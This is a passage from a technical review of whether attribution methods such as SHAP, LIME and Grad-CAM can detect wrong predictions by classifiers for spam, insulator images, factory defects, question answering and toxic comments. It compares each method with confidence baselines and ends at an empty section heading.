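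Confidence has a high AUROC in that row, but to catch 95% of the errors, a confidence detector must also reject 63% of the true positives. This suggests that the logistic regression made a few false positives with very high confidence. All eight variants of X-MAP had a lower false-rejection rate, though the worst were only slightly lower. Under the argument, we should expect errors like these, which are confident but made for untypical reasons. They don't seem to be common enough in the other five rows to make X-MAP the better detector.

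It's unclear how far these results extend to real mail. Zhang and colleagues balanced the classes in both datasets by adding messages generated by a large language model. If synthetic spam is more uniform than real spam, correct spam predictions would cluster more tightly and false positives would stand out more than they do in practice. The paper gives detailed results only for text messages. For phishing emails, it reports only that the divergences show the same qualitative pattern. None of the three classifiers resembles the neural networks that many current filters use.

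### Re-accepting rejected messages

Zhang and colleagues also propose using X-MAP after a confidence detector. The detector rejects enough predictions to catch 95% of the errors, and X-MAP then re-accepts the rejected messages whose topics match the profile. The recovery rate is the share of rejected correct predictions that X-MAP re-accepts, and the leakage rate is the share of rejected errors that it re-accepts.

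With logistic regression, the counts imply that the detector rejected 957 correct predictions and 506 errors. Using plain topic shares, X-MAP restored 903 of the correct predictions (94%) and 78 of the errors (15%), which suggests that the SHAP pattern contains information that confidence doesn't. But restoring those errors reduced the share of errors caught from 95% to about 80%. A user who accepts 80% could also have recovered many correct predictions by lowering the detector's own threshold. The paper doesn't report how many, so the size of X-MAP's contribution is unknown.

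Leakage is higher with the other classifiers. The highest recovery rate, 98% with naive Bayes, came with a leakage rate of 68%, as X-MAP re-accepted 192 of 281 errors. The paper scores each result by subtracting the leaked errors from the restored correct predictions, which treats a missed phishing message as no worse than an unnecessary check. With the support vector machine, X-MAP's scores range from 2,513 to 2,699. But the detector had rejected about 3,055 correct predictions and only 188 errors, so switching it off and re-accepting every rejected prediction would have scored about 2,867, higher than any variant of X-MAP.

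A test of how well X-MAP ranks the messages that the confidence detector rejected also supports the combination. The AUROCs are high, for example 0.95 for the logistic regression's spam predictions with plain topic shares. However, for five of the eight variants, all four logistic regression results match those on the full test set to four decimal places. Two different sets of messages are very unlikely to produce identical results, so some of these figures may be copying errors.

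### Second classifiers trained on SHAP values

A more direct approach is to train a second model on the SHAP values to learn which patterns go with errors. Arslan, Lebichot and colleagues did this in *Towards Refined Classifications Driven by SHAP Explanations* (2022), using nine tabular datasets, mostly about fraud, loans and other banking matters. Their first classifier was a gradient boosting model, which combines many small decision trees. They then trained a neural network on its SHAP values and used it to re-examine either the positive predictions or the negative ones.

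The two-step system had the best F1 score on seven of the nine datasets for positive predictions, and also on seven for negative predictions. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, and recall, the share of true positives that the system flags.) The improvements over the first classifier alone were small. For positive predictions, they ranged from a loss of 0.09 points to a gain of 1.85, with a median gain of 0.34, and the difference was not statistically significant. For negative predictions, the average gain was 0.70 points, and the difference was significant at the 10% level. SHAP patterns thus helped more with negative predictions here, the reverse of what X-MAP showed. Arslan and colleagues suggest that the second model had more negative predictions to learn from, because positives were the minority in all their datasets.

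Any such gain could come from the SHAP values or merely from having a second model trained on labelled mistakes. Arslan and colleagues ran a control in which the neural network received the original features instead of the SHAP values. This version did worse than the single classifier on six of the nine datasets for positive predictions, and on one of the bank's own datasets F1 dropped from 90.4 to 78.8. So a second model alone doesn't explain the improvement.

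The control leaves another explanation open. Neural networks often do worse than boosted trees on tables, and one network had to learn from the original features alone. The other received SHAP values, which gave it the results of the first model's training, including, in effect, its score. A fairer control would have received the original features plus the score. Arslan and colleagues also report the best result over nine candidate thresholds per step, which gives a single classifier nine chances and a two-step system 81. This difference may matter because the median gain is only a third of a point.

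Security researchers have used similar designs. A "classification verifier" for malicious websites and malware, also from 2022, takes an explanation method's output as input and flags classifications that look unreliable. Mia, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *Visually Analyze SHAP Plots to Diagnose Misclassifications in ML-based Intrusion Detection*, describe two earlier filters for false alarms. One is a second model trained on attributions, and the other measures how many standard deviations an alarm's SHAP values lie from the mean of similar cases. The drawbacks they list include a threshold that must be chosen by hand and a drop in the number of real attacks detected.

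Their own method leaves the decision to an analyst. It computes the average SHAP values of past true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, usually for the top 20 features. When the model reports an attack, the analyst sees a bar chart of the new SHAP values over the averages for true positives and for false positives, and judges which averages the new values overlap more. If the two look equally close, the analyst accepts the model's prediction.

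This is much the same idea as X-MAP with an extra profile for errors, and a program could count the overlapping bars in the charts just as well. The extra profile is useful only if errors resemble one another. If half of the false alarms come from video calls and half from software updates, their average may look like neither. The profile also requires enough labelled errors to average, and these take a long time to collect because a good classifier makes few errors.

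Explaining errors after the fact is easier than detecting them, and other work on intrusion detection only explains them. *XAI and Statistical Analysis for Reliable Intrusion Detection in the UAVIDS-2025 Dataset* (2026) examines the SHAP values of known misclassifications of drone network traffic and concludes that certain features contribute unusually strongly to some of them. Using this pattern to detect errors would also require knowing how many correct predictions share it. Johnsen and colleagues separate detection from explanation. In their system, a detector such as DOCTOR first flags a prediction, and a person then looks into what might have gone wrong, for example by checking whether a patient's age is extreme for the dataset.

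### Attribution features for language models

The best evidence on where the gain comes from predates X-MAP and concerns text. In *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, Ye and Durrett (2021) applied a question-answering model trained on the SQuAD dataset to other datasets where it made many more mistakes. They labelled 500 of its answers in each new dataset as right or wrong. They then used these labelled answers to train a calibrator, a second model (here a random forest) that predicts whether an answer is correct.

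The calibrator doesn't see the attribution of each individual word. It receives sums over kinds of words, such as the total attribution to proper nouns in the question:

$$F(v, x) = \sum_{i \,:\, v \in V(x_i)} \phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the attribution of word $x_i$, $V(x_i)$ is the set of properties the word has, and $v$ is one property. The idea is that a model is more likely to answer a question wrongly if it ignores the names in it. These are partial sums, so the model's confidence doesn't determine them.

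The study is especially useful because of one of its baselines. Ye and Durrett trained another random forest on the same 500 examples with all the same information except the attributions. Its inputs were the model's probabilities, the length of the text and the kinds of words in it. We can compare this baseline with confidence alone to see how much a second model trained on labelled errors helps, and with the full calibrator to see how much the attributions add.

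They tested on three question-answering datasets and two sentence-pair tasks. SQuAD-Adv adds a misleading sentence to each text, while TriviaQA and HotpotQA contain other kinds of text and question. In QNLI, the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, and in MRPC, whether two sentences mean the same thing. For question answering, the table gives the area under a curve of answer quality against coverage. For the sentence-pair tasks, it gives AUROC times 100. Higher is better for both.

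| Dataset | Confidence | Second model without attributions | With LIME | With SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD-Adv | 70.9 | 77.4 | 83.9 | 82.9 |
| TriviaQA | 76.7 | 77.6 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| HotpotQA | 75.7 | 76.6 | 78.2 | 77.8 |
| QNLI | 41.2 | 82.0 | 82.6 | 81.9 |
| MRPC | 50.0 | 79.3 | 81.0 | 80.7 |

On SQuAD-Adv, the attributions and the second model each account for half of the 13-point improvement with LIME. If the model answers only the quarter of the questions that the calibrator ranks highest, its F1 score is 92.3, compared with 82.9 without attributions. This large effect is expected because the errors all have the same cause, the misleading sentence, which resembles the question closely enough to fool the model.

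On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, which are more realistic, attributions add 0.6 to 1.6 points. These gains are small but probably real, since they held up over 20 random splits of the data. On the sentence tasks, almost all the improvement comes from the second model. On QNLI, the original model does no better than chance and SHAP adds nothing, because the random forest has in effect learned the new task by itself.

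A developer with access to the model's parameters can instead use the five hundred labels to train the model further on the new data, and then rely on its confidence. In Ye and Durrett's tests, this approach scored 92.7 on SQuAD-Adv and 82.5 on HotpotQA, far above the calibrator. On TriviaQA the calibrator did slightly better, 78.7 against 77.6. Attribution-based calibrators are therefore most attractive when the model is available only as a service, but LIME and SHAP then need many paid queries to explain each answer.

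A calibrator trained on one dataset sometimes works on another. One trained on HotpotQA scored 77.9 on TriviaQA, and one trained on TriviaQA scored 77.0 on HotpotQA, both slightly better than confidence. But every transfer to or from SQuAD-Adv did worse than confidence, evidently because the pattern of errors that made attributions so valuable there was specific to that dataset. Results improved when SQuAD questions were mixed into both the training and the test data. The LIME calibrator then came first in all nine combinations of datasets.

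Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023), in *CATfOOD*, criticise these calibrators for losing the meaning of words, because a sum over proper nouns is the same whichever names the model relied on. They select the words with the highest attributions and give the calibrator a compressed average of the model's own numerical representations of those words. They also train the question-answering model on slightly altered questions written by larger language models. They report that the new features improve the calibrator, and that calibrators do better when the attributions concentrate on a few words. But the new features make the source of the gain harder to identify, because they also give the calibrator information about a passage's subject, and some subjects may be more difficult than others. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the selected words with words chosen at random.

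### Patterns that change while the model stays the same

All these methods compare a new attribution with earlier ones, so they depend on attributions keeping their meaning. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) shows how this can fail. Take a model that uses only a feature $B$, through some function $g(B)$, and a second feature $R$ that it ignores. Conditional SHAP, which fills in missing features according to how they vary together in the data, gives $R$ the value

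$$\phi_R = \frac{1}{2}\bigl(E[g(B) \mid R = r] - E[g(B)]\bigr)$$

This isn't zero if $R$ and $B$ are correlated. Suppose the model's average output is 0.5. If its output for files with $R = r$ averages 0.8 in one collection, $R$ gets a SHAP value of +0.15. If it averages 0.3 for such files in another collection with the same overall average, $R$ gets -0.10. The model is the same and may classify the file correctly both times, but a detector that splits SHAP values by sign would move $R$ from the positive group to the negative one.

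Versions of SHAP that treat features as independent avoid this problem because they give unused features a value of zero, but they have other weaknesses, such as evaluating the model on combinations of features that never occur. The pattern also depends on the explanation method. *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection* (2024) criticises studies in that field for overlooking that different methods identify different features as influential. A profile of typical reasons is therefore valid only for the explanation method and data that produced it, and a large divergence on new data may mean only that the data have changed.

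## The view that heatmaps expose errors in image classifiers

Suppose a network classifies a photographed insulator as broken, and its heatmap is brightest over a patch of sky. An engineer would distrust this prediction however high the network's confidence score. People who use heatmaps to detect errors expect many wrong predictions to rest on evidence that is in an odd place or spread unusually widely over the image. In X-MAP, Zhang and colleagues relied on much the same idea when they compared groups of words.

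A heatmap can contain information that the class score lacks. The score determines the sum of the complete class activation map but not where its hot spots are, so two equally confident predictions can have very different heatmaps. But Selvaraju and colleagues found that many of VGG-16's wrong predictions also had reasonable-looking heatmaps.

### Unusual heatmaps of power-line insulators

Floreale, Baraldi and colleagues (2025), in *Automated processing of eXplainable Artificial Intelligence outputs in deep learning models*, tested the idea on drone photographs of insulator shells, the discs that make up power-line insulators. The dataset has 13,336 healthy shells, 2,564 damaged by flashover (an electrical discharge across the surface) and 1,204 broken ones. The team trained two convolutional networks, MobileNetV3 Small and EfficientNet-B0, to distinguish the three classes. Both were about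 91% accurate overall but did worse on the two kinds of fault.

For each image, they computed a Grad-CAM heatmap $y$ for the predicted class. They then used Deep SAD, an anomaly detection method, to train another network $\varphi$ that turns each heatmap into a point described by ten numbers. Training pulls the heatmaps of correct predictions towards a centre $c$ and pushes those of known errors away from it. Apart from a scaling factor, it minimises

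$$\sum_{\text{correct}} \lVert \varphi(y) - c \rVert^2 + \eta \sum_{\text{wrong}} \frac{1}{\lVert \varphi(y) - c \rVert^2}$$

The weight $\eta$ was 10 or 100, because errors are rare and would otherwise have little effect on training. Each predicted fault class has its own centre, and a person checks any new image whose heatmap is too far from the centre of its predicted class.

Floreale and colleagues describe in detail one test set of 49 images that EfficientNet classified as flashover, 16 of them wrongly. The counts below follow from the totals and percentages they give.

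| Distance from the centre | Correct | Wrong | Share wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| under 0.4 | 28 | 7 | 20% |
| 0.4 to 1.1 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| over 1.1 | 0 | 4 | 100% |

The distance is clearly somewhat related to correctness. If we treat images in the same row as tied, the error-detection AUROC is about 0.72. But almost half of the errors are in the top row, among the most typical heatmaps. To keep the number of checks low, Floreale and colleagues chose a strict threshold of 1.9, which caught 3 of the 16 errors with no false alarms. A threshold of 0.2 would have caught 10 errors but also flagged 10 correct predictions.

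The method raised accuracy by 8 percentage points and sent 15% of the images to a person, averaged over both networks and both kinds of fault. These figures cover only the images that a network had assigned to a fault class. They also assume that the person always gives the right answer, so the gain equals the share of images that were misclassified and flagged. In the example above, catching 3 errors in 49 images would be a gain of 6 points.

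The only competing detector in the study was a faithfulness score. To compute it, the study divided each image into a 16 by 16 grid, blanked out random selections of 20% of the cells, and recorded how much the network's output changed. The score is the correlation between these changes and the importance the heatmap gave to the blanked cells. The study treated a low score as a sign of an error. Errors are the positive class for the F1 scores in the table.

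| Network and predicted fault | Gain, Deep SAD | Checked, Deep SAD | F1, Deep SAD | Gain, faithfulness | Checked, faithfulness | F1, faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EfficientNet, flashover | 8.5 | 19% | 0.37 | 9.2 | 12% | 0.35 |
| EfficientNet, broken | 6.4 | 11% | 0.37 | 12.9 | 45% | 0.22 |
| MobileNet, flashover | 9.9 | 15% | 0.50 | 26.2 | 92% | 0.44 |
| MobileNet, broken | 7.3 | 15% | 0.36 | 12.1 | 32% | 0.32 |

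Deep SAD has the higher F1 in every row, but most of the differences are small compared with the variation between test sets. The standard deviation of F1 was about 0.2 for Deep SAD and often larger for the faithfulness score. In the first row, the faithfulness score achieved a slightly larger gain with fewer checks. It was useless for MobileNet's flashover predictions, where it flagged nearly every image for human review.

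Checking images at random would also raise accuracy, so it's worth asking how much Deep SAD improves on that. The gain of 26 points in the third row implies that at least a quarter of those predictions were wrong. Checking a random 15% of them would then have gained about 4 points, compared with 9.9 for Deep SAD. (The figures don't quite fit together, because the paper also reports that 83.9% of MobileNet's flashover predictions were correct, which leaves room for a gain of only 16 points. With that error rate, random checks would have gained even less.)

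Floreale and colleagues did not run a confidence baseline, which needs no heatmaps. They could have sent the 15% of images with the lowest top class probability to a person and counted the errors. Deep SAD may have recovered some of this confidence information from the heatmaps, since the brightness of a Grad-CAM heatmap is partly tied to the class score. They also did not train Deep SAD on the photographs themselves, a control that would have shown whether the heatmaps matter or whether any second model trained on labelled errors does as well. Ye and Durrett used a baseline to answer that question for text.

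In one image, the network correctly predicted flashover, but the heatmap highlighted an identification tag printed on the shell, and Deep SAD placed the heatmap far from the centre. This is useful to a developer because it shows that the network relies on an irrelevant feature, but for error detection it's a false alarm. In another image, a healthy shell had a stain that resembled flashover damage. The network misclassified the shell, the heatmap highlighted the stain, and Deep SAD placed the heatmap close to the centre, with those of correct predictions. A method that looks for unusual heatmaps can't be expected to catch this kind of error.

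The results also depend on the explanation method. Deep SAD did about as well on MobileNet's broken shells with CartoonX, another way of highlighting image regions, as it did with Grad-CAM. But it failed on flashover, where CartoonX produced jittery, disconnected patches.

### Comparing two heatmaps of the same image

In *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) look for defects that a factory inspection network has missed. Their method compares different heatmaps of the same image with each other instead of with earlier heatmaps, so it needs no labelled errors for training.

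Grad-CAM produces a separate heatmap for each class, so it can show the evidence for a defect even when the network has classified the surface as clean. In Dong and colleagues' images, FullGrad, which combines gradients from all layers of the network, gave nearly the same heatmap for both classes. They therefore treat it as class-agnostic, a map of anything that stands out from the background. If the network has missed a real defect, the Grad-CAM defect heatmap and the FullGrad heatmap should both highlight it, whereas a clean surface has no defect for both to highlight.

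They turn each heatmap into a region by keeping only its bright parts. To compare two regions, they use the intersection over union (IoU), the area that the regions share divided by the total area they cover. With $D$ for the defect region, $B$ for the clean-surface region and $F$ for the FullGrad region, the score is

$$\Delta\mathrm{IoU} = \mathrm{IoU}(D, F) - \mathrm{IoU}(B, F)$$

For example, in an image of 100 cells, $F$ might cover 20. If $D$ covers 16 cells and shares 12 of them with $F$, the two cover 24 cells together and their IoU is 0.5. If $B$ covers 80 cells and shares 5 with $F$, their IoU is 5/95, or about 0.05. The score is the difference, about 0.45. If the network classifies this image as clean, Dong and colleagues would flag it, because its score exceeds their threshold of 0.2.

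Some missed defects are too faint to show up in the heatmaps. To reveal them, Dong and colleagues borrow a technique from adversarial attacks. Before computing the heatmaps, they alter the image in two small steps, each in the direction that most increases the network's defect score. This also makes clean surfaces begin to look defective.

They tested the method on two sets of photographs of metal parts. The smaller test set has only 16 defective parts, and the network missed one. $\Delta\mathrm{IoU}$ flagged that part, but also 21 of the 105 clean parts. The larger test set has 110 defective and 894 clean parts. The table shows the results for VGG16 with and without an added attention module, CBAM.

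| Network and detector | Missed defects caught | Clean parts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16, confidence below 0.95 | 2 of 19 | 13 of 887 | 13% |
| VGG16, $\Delta\mathrm{IoU}$ | 10 of 19 | 64 of 887 | 14% |
| VGG16, $\Delta\mathrm{IoU}$ on altered images | 17 of 19 | 468 of 887 | 4% |
| VGG16 with CBAM, $\Delta\mathrm{IoU}$ | 10 of 14 | 118 of 881 | 8% |
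| VGG16 with CBAM, $\Delta\mathrm{IoU}$ on altered images | 14 of 14 | 631 of 881 | 2% |

The paper's headline claim of 100% recall comes from the last row, where the detector flagged 645 (72%) of the 895 parts that the network had classified as clean. A random selection of that size would catch about 10 of the 14 missed defects on average, and all 14 only about 1% of the time. The score therefore contains some information, but a factory that used it this way would have to inspect most of its good parts by hand. The paper reports 96.4% accuracy for this setting, but that figure excludes every flagged part, so it covers only 359 of the 1,004 parts in the test set.

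Without the alterations, $\Delta\mathrm{IoU}$ is much more practical. It caught 10 of VGG16's 19 missed defects, whereas the confidence detector caught 2. Dong and colleagues conclude from this that confidence can't effectively reveal an error. But they tried only one confidence threshold, which flagged 15 parts, while $\Delta\mathrm{IoU}$ flagged 74. The two methods' flags were right about equally often. A fair comparison would require raising the confidence threshold until the confidence detector also flagged 74 parts, or reporting an AUROC for both methods.

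The network made many of these errors with high confidence. Of the 19 missed defects, 17 had a confidence above 0.95, as did 874 of the 887 clean parts, so a cut-off of 0.95 can't separate the two groups. Their confidence scores may still differ above 0.95, as those of correct and wrong predictions did in Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests on handwritten digits.

### Earlier work on driving

Methods for telling when a network's output may be wrong existed before Dong and colleagues proposed their criterion, which they believe is the first. Confidence baselines are a decade old, and researchers working on driving models had also looked inside networks for signs of failure long before the criterion appeared. By 2019, some of them were using saliency maps to predict the failures of driving models.

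*Did You Miss the Sign?* (2019) describes an alarm for traffic signs that a detector has overlooked. Even when the detector doesn't report a sign, some of its internal feature maps are often active at the sign's location, an observation close to the one behind $\Delta\mathrm{IoU}$. The alarm finds these active regions and compares them with the true positions of signs in the training images. It labels regions that overlap a real sign enough as failures and the rest as imposters. A second classifier then learns to distinguish the two from the feature maps.

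Looking inside the network makes particular sense for finding missed signs, because a detector that overlooks a sign reports no box there and so no confidence to check. An image classifier gives every prediction a probability, so heatmaps have to be compared with a stronger baseline.

The sign alarm works directly on the feature maps and doesn't compute an attribution. More recent driving research has often done the same. *LFA* (2026) reports that earlier error predictors for object detectors learned from activation patterns in the detector's main network. Those predictors were trained on the average precision of a whole frame, which can stay high even when the detector misses a pedestrian. *LFA* instead counts a frame as an error if the detector misses any object in it.

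Grad-CAM compresses hundreds of feature maps into one coarse grid. A second model trained to detect errors from the feature maps themselves has access to all the information the heatmap discards. The heatmap may still be easier to learn from when there are only a few dozen labelled errors, as in the insulator study. Neither Floreale and colleagues nor Dong and colleagues compared their detectors with one trained on feature maps.

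### How many pixels it takes to guarantee a prediction

Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measure how widely the evidence is spread in a more formal way. Their explanation isn't a heatmap with a score for every pixel. It is a set of pixels $A$ that guarantees the prediction: as long as these pixels keep their values, the predicted class can't change, even if every other pixel varies by up to $\varepsilon$. In symbols, for every altered image $x'$,

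$$x'_i = x_i \text{ for } i \in A \ \text{ and } \ |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for } i \notin A \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{class}(x') = \operatorname{class}(x)$$

To find such a set, their program goes through the pixels, starting with those that seem to matter least. It leaves a pixel out of the explanation if a verification tool can prove that the prediction would stay the same under any allowed changes to that pixel and all those already left out. Otherwise it keeps the pixel. Removing any pixel from the final set would lose the guarantee, though a different set might be smaller.

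Wrong predictions tend to have larger explanations. In a small network for MNIST, a dataset of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for wrong ones, with $\varepsilon$ at 5%. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues trained the network to resist adversarial attacks, though the averages fell to 128 and 311.

A simple case suggests why, and also why explanation size may add little information beyond confidence. Suppose a two-class linear classifier takes 100 pixels, each with a weight of 0.5 or -0.5. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, each freed pixel can move the score towards the threshold by at most 0.025. A prediction with a margin of 1 can have 40 free pixels, so its explanation has 60. A prediction with a margin of 2 can have 80, so its explanation has 20. Ignoring limits on pixel brightness, the size depends only on the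 margin. The same is true if the weights are unequal, as long as the program frees the pixels with the smallest absolute weights first. In a linear model of this kind, explanation size therefore gives the same information as confidence but takes longer to compute. A neural network isn't linear, so two equally confident predictions can differ in how easily small changes overturn them. Any extra information about errors would have to come from this difference.

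Wu and colleagues tested explanation size as an error detector on 500 correct and 500 wrong predictions from MNIST, and the same number of each from GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs. They compared its AUROC with that of the maximum softmax probability, the confidence baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel. They describe explanation size as competitive on both datasets. That is a modest claim for a method that takes about half a minute for one digit and several minutes for a traffic sign.

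For the combination of size and confidence, they report accuracy instead of AUROC. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each prediction according to the most similar ones in its training data, was trained on both numbers for 700 of the predictions and tested on the other 300. It correctly identified whether a prediction was right or wrong 82% of the time on MNIST and 73% on GTSRB. Other types of classifier did about equally well. Without the accuracy for confidence alone, we can't tell whether size contributed anything.

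These accuracies also come from an artificial mixture in which half of the predictions are wrong, whereas the small MNIST network misclassifies about 6% of digits. At that error rate, if a detector correctly judged 82% of the right predictions and 82% of the wrong ones, fewer than a quarter of the predictions it flagged as wrong would be errors.

Explanation size did better at detecting unfamiliar kinds of images. When Wu and colleagues gave a digit classifier pictures of traffic signs or everyday objects, size distinguished these from real digits with AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.93, in both cases higher than confidence. Most ordinary errors, however, involve sloppy versions of familiar digits.

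### Adversarial inputs

Researchers have also used SHAP values to detect adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier fail. A typical detector is a second classifier trained to distinguish the SHAP values of attacked inputs from those of untouched ones. Because it learns to recognise tampering, its success doesn't show that ordinary errors are detectable. An attack algorithm changes many inputs in a similar way and can leave a common trace in their attributions, while ordinary errors have many causes and occur on inputs from the same source as the correctly classified ones. The two tasks are easy to confuse if a test contains only untouched inputs that the classifier gets right and attacked inputs that it gets wrong, since tampering and error then coincide. Wu and colleagues measured explanation sizes rather than SHAP values, but their results illustrate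 the difference. Explanations averaged 466 pixels for attacked digits that the network still classified correctly and 399 for untouched digits that it got wrong. A threshold between these averages would tend to flag correct predictions on attacked digits and miss ordinary errors.

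## Whether intuitive or faithful attributions track correctness

An automatic detector learns from past predictions which attributions tend to accompany errors. People who read attributions usually just ask whether the explanation makes sense. If it does, and it also seems to describe the model accurately, they may conclude that the prediction is right. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausibility, which is how intuitive an attribution is, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes the model. Neither definition involves the true label, so only data can show whether either quality goes with correct predictions.

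### How researchers measure the two qualities

Researchers measure how intuitive an attribution is by comparing it with human annotations. Someone marks the words or pixels that justify a label, and the researchers calculate how well the attribution overlaps with them. If a bird covers 20 cells of an image and a heatmap highlights 10 cells, 8 of them on the bird, the heatmap has a precision of 80% and a recall of 40%. Some studies use much easier tests, such as the pointing game, which a heatmap passes if its brightest pixel falls inside the marked region. Tjoa and Guan call this criterion extremely loose in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*.

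Tests of faithfulness usually mask part of the input and record how the model's output changes. Sufficiency measures how well the highest-scoring words reproduce the prediction on their own, and comprehensiveness measures how much the predicted probability falls without them. For example, a filter might give a message a spam probability of 0.90, with "prize" and "claim" ranked highest by the attribution. If the probability is still 0.85 when only those two words remain, they are nearly sufficient. If it falls to 0.30 when only those two words are removed, they also account for most of what the filter relied on. Neither test uses the true label, so the results would be the same if the message were a newsletter from a real lottery and the filter had misclassified it.

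Faithfulness can also change while accuracy doesn't. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) trained a language model to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a court case concerns, then trained a second version with an added penalty meant to reduce stereotyping. Classification performance was unchanged, but the SHAP values got worse on sufficiency, a measure of faithfulness, in all five training runs and at all three thresholds tested. Sufficiency also got worse in a control version whose penalty used shuffled word pairs.

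That study compares whole models, so it doesn't show whether attributions within one model are less faithful when the prediction is wrong. Floreale and colleagues tried using a faithfulness score to detect errors on insulator images, but it worked poorly for one of their networks.

### Right and wrong predictions, intuitive and odd attributions

Intuitive attributions do not reliably indicate correct predictions, because it is easy to find correct predictions with odd attributions and wrong predictions with intuitive ones.

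| | Intuitive attribution | Odd attribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Right prediction** | An abusive comment, flagged for its insults | A harmless comment, accepted because of "away", "war" and "to" |
| **Wrong prediction** | A goldfish called a roundworm, with the heatmap on the fish | A jay called a little blue heron because of the wetland around it |

Both examples in the top row come from Dhara and Sheth's *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of a neural network that flags toxic comments on news sites. When the network correctly flagged an abusive comment, SHAP gave high values to explicit insults and emotionally loaded words, as a moderator would expect.

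The network also accepted a harmless comment with a probability of 99.7%. Dhara and Sheth explained this prediction with Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that adds up the model's gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one. The words with the highest scores were "away", "war", "to" and "firms". These words don't suggest that a comment is harmless, but the prediction was right. Odd attributions may be common for negative predictions. Comments are usually harmless because they lack insults, and an attribution can only highlight words that are present.

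A network can also make a correct prediction by relying on the background. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, examined a photograph that a network had classified as a goldfish. Other explanation methods gave plausible descriptions, but the phrase that most influenced the network's score was "glass aquarium". Goldfish often live in aquariums, so a network can classify many goldfish photographs correctly without recognising the fish.

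In *Explaining Failure*, Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues gave VGG16 a photograph of a goldfish, which it labelled "roundworm". They drew heatmaps with five methods, including Grad-CAM and LIME, and found that the network was focusing on the fish, so the heatmaps looked reasonable even though the label was plainly wrong.

To find out what had gone wrong, Hartley and colleagues looked for filters (the parts of a network that respond to particular visual patterns) that were unusually active for a goldfish image. One responded strongly to the lower fish in the picture, and the training images that activated it most showed wheels. When they blanked out the lower fish, the network classified the photograph correctly. The heatmaps had shown where the evidence was, but the network had misidentified it.

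Many ordinary errors are confusions between classes that look alike. For example, the networks VGG16 and ResNet50 called a pop bottle a beer bottle, a moving van a trailer truck and a paper towel toilet tissue. Because the two classes look so similar, we should expect the evidence for the wrong class to be on the right object.

Misclassifying the jay as a little blue heron is the kind of error that people hope to catch. Yamauchi and colleagues found that "wetland habitat" strongly influenced the network's prediction, and that most training images of this heron showed wetlands. An attribution to the background might well make a careful reader suspicious, but the same reader would also suspect the correct classification of the goldfish in its aquarium.

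### What a reader can conclude from an attribution

Odd attributions are evidence of error only if they are more common among wrong predictions than among right ones. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions and 100 are wrong. If 30% of the wrong predictions and 10% of the right ones have odd attributions, there are 120 odd attributions, and 30 of them belong to errors. An odd attribution is then a useful warning, because it raises the chance of an error from 10% to 25%. An intuitive attribution is much less informative, because it lowers the chance only to about 8%.

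A faithful attribution shows which cue a model relied on. To judge whether the prediction is correct, a reader also needs to know how often images with that cue belong to the predicted class. Suppose a network labels every photograph of an aquarium "goldfish", and 95 in 100 such photographs do show goldfish. Each prediction then has a 95% chance of being right, even though the aquarium is a poor reason for it. If the network also labels every photograph of a wetland "heron", but only 20 in 100 show herons, each of those predictions is probably wrong. Attributions that identify the aquarium and the wetland as the cues are equally faithful, so a faithful attribution can identify the cue behind a wrong prediction without showing that the cue is unreliable.

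Sometimes a reader can check the highlighted evidence directly. An engineer who sees a heatmap highlight a stain may recognise that it isn't electrical damage and reject the prediction. This inference is valid, but the heatmap only shows the engineer where to look, and the missing label comes from the engineer's own knowledge. User studies are needed to test whether heatmaps help people in this way.

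Faithfulness may also be too weak a requirement. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, point out that an explanation can be faithful and still trivial. They start with all the functions the model might be, given its prediction for one input, and remove those that would have produced a different explanation. They call an explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex, meaning less able to fit random noise. By this standard, SHAP values aren't informative about decision trees in general, though they are for shallow ones.

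Given this result, a developer can't count on a single set of SHAP values to work out how a complicated model behaves on similar inputs, which is one natural way to judge whether to trust a prediction. The result doesn't rule out error detection, which needs only a statistical association between attributions and errors.

### Trigger words in false positives

Dhara and Sheth suggest that attributions can help moderators by exposing typical mistakes. Their network classified 94% of 4,000 test comments correctly. It flagged 314 comments as toxic, 118 of them wrongly, and missed 120 toxic ones. In some of the false positives, the SHAP attributions concentrated on a single trigger, such as a swear word or a political term. One was a sarcastic comment about Hillary Clinton looking down on the "deplorable masses".

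This is a believable explanation of the network's false positives, but to detect errors, a moderator would need a pattern that is more common among the 118 false positives than among the 196 true positives. Dhara and Sheth give examples but no counts. In a summary table, they describe the attributions for true positives as spread over several words and those for false positives as concentrated on one. But they also write that a small number of words drove the true positive they illustrate with SHAP. If a few strong words drive most of the network's flags, heavy reliance on a few words won't distinguish the mistakes.

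They also chose their examples partly by confidence, to avoid borderline cases, so the examples may not be typical of the network's errors. Toxicity labels are also less clear-cut than animal labels. A comment counts as toxic if its toxicity score is at least 0.5, so a comment just below this line is labelled non-toxic even though its wording may be quite hostile. If the network calls such a comment toxic, the prediction counts as an error, even though SHAP could highlight exactly the words that people disagreed about.

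Attributions for false negatives are reportedly weak and diffuse, as expected when a network detects little evidence of toxicity. This pattern explains why the network missed an indirect insult, but it would be a poor way to find such errors, because thousands of harmless comments should show it too.

### Faithfulness scores on misclassified photographs

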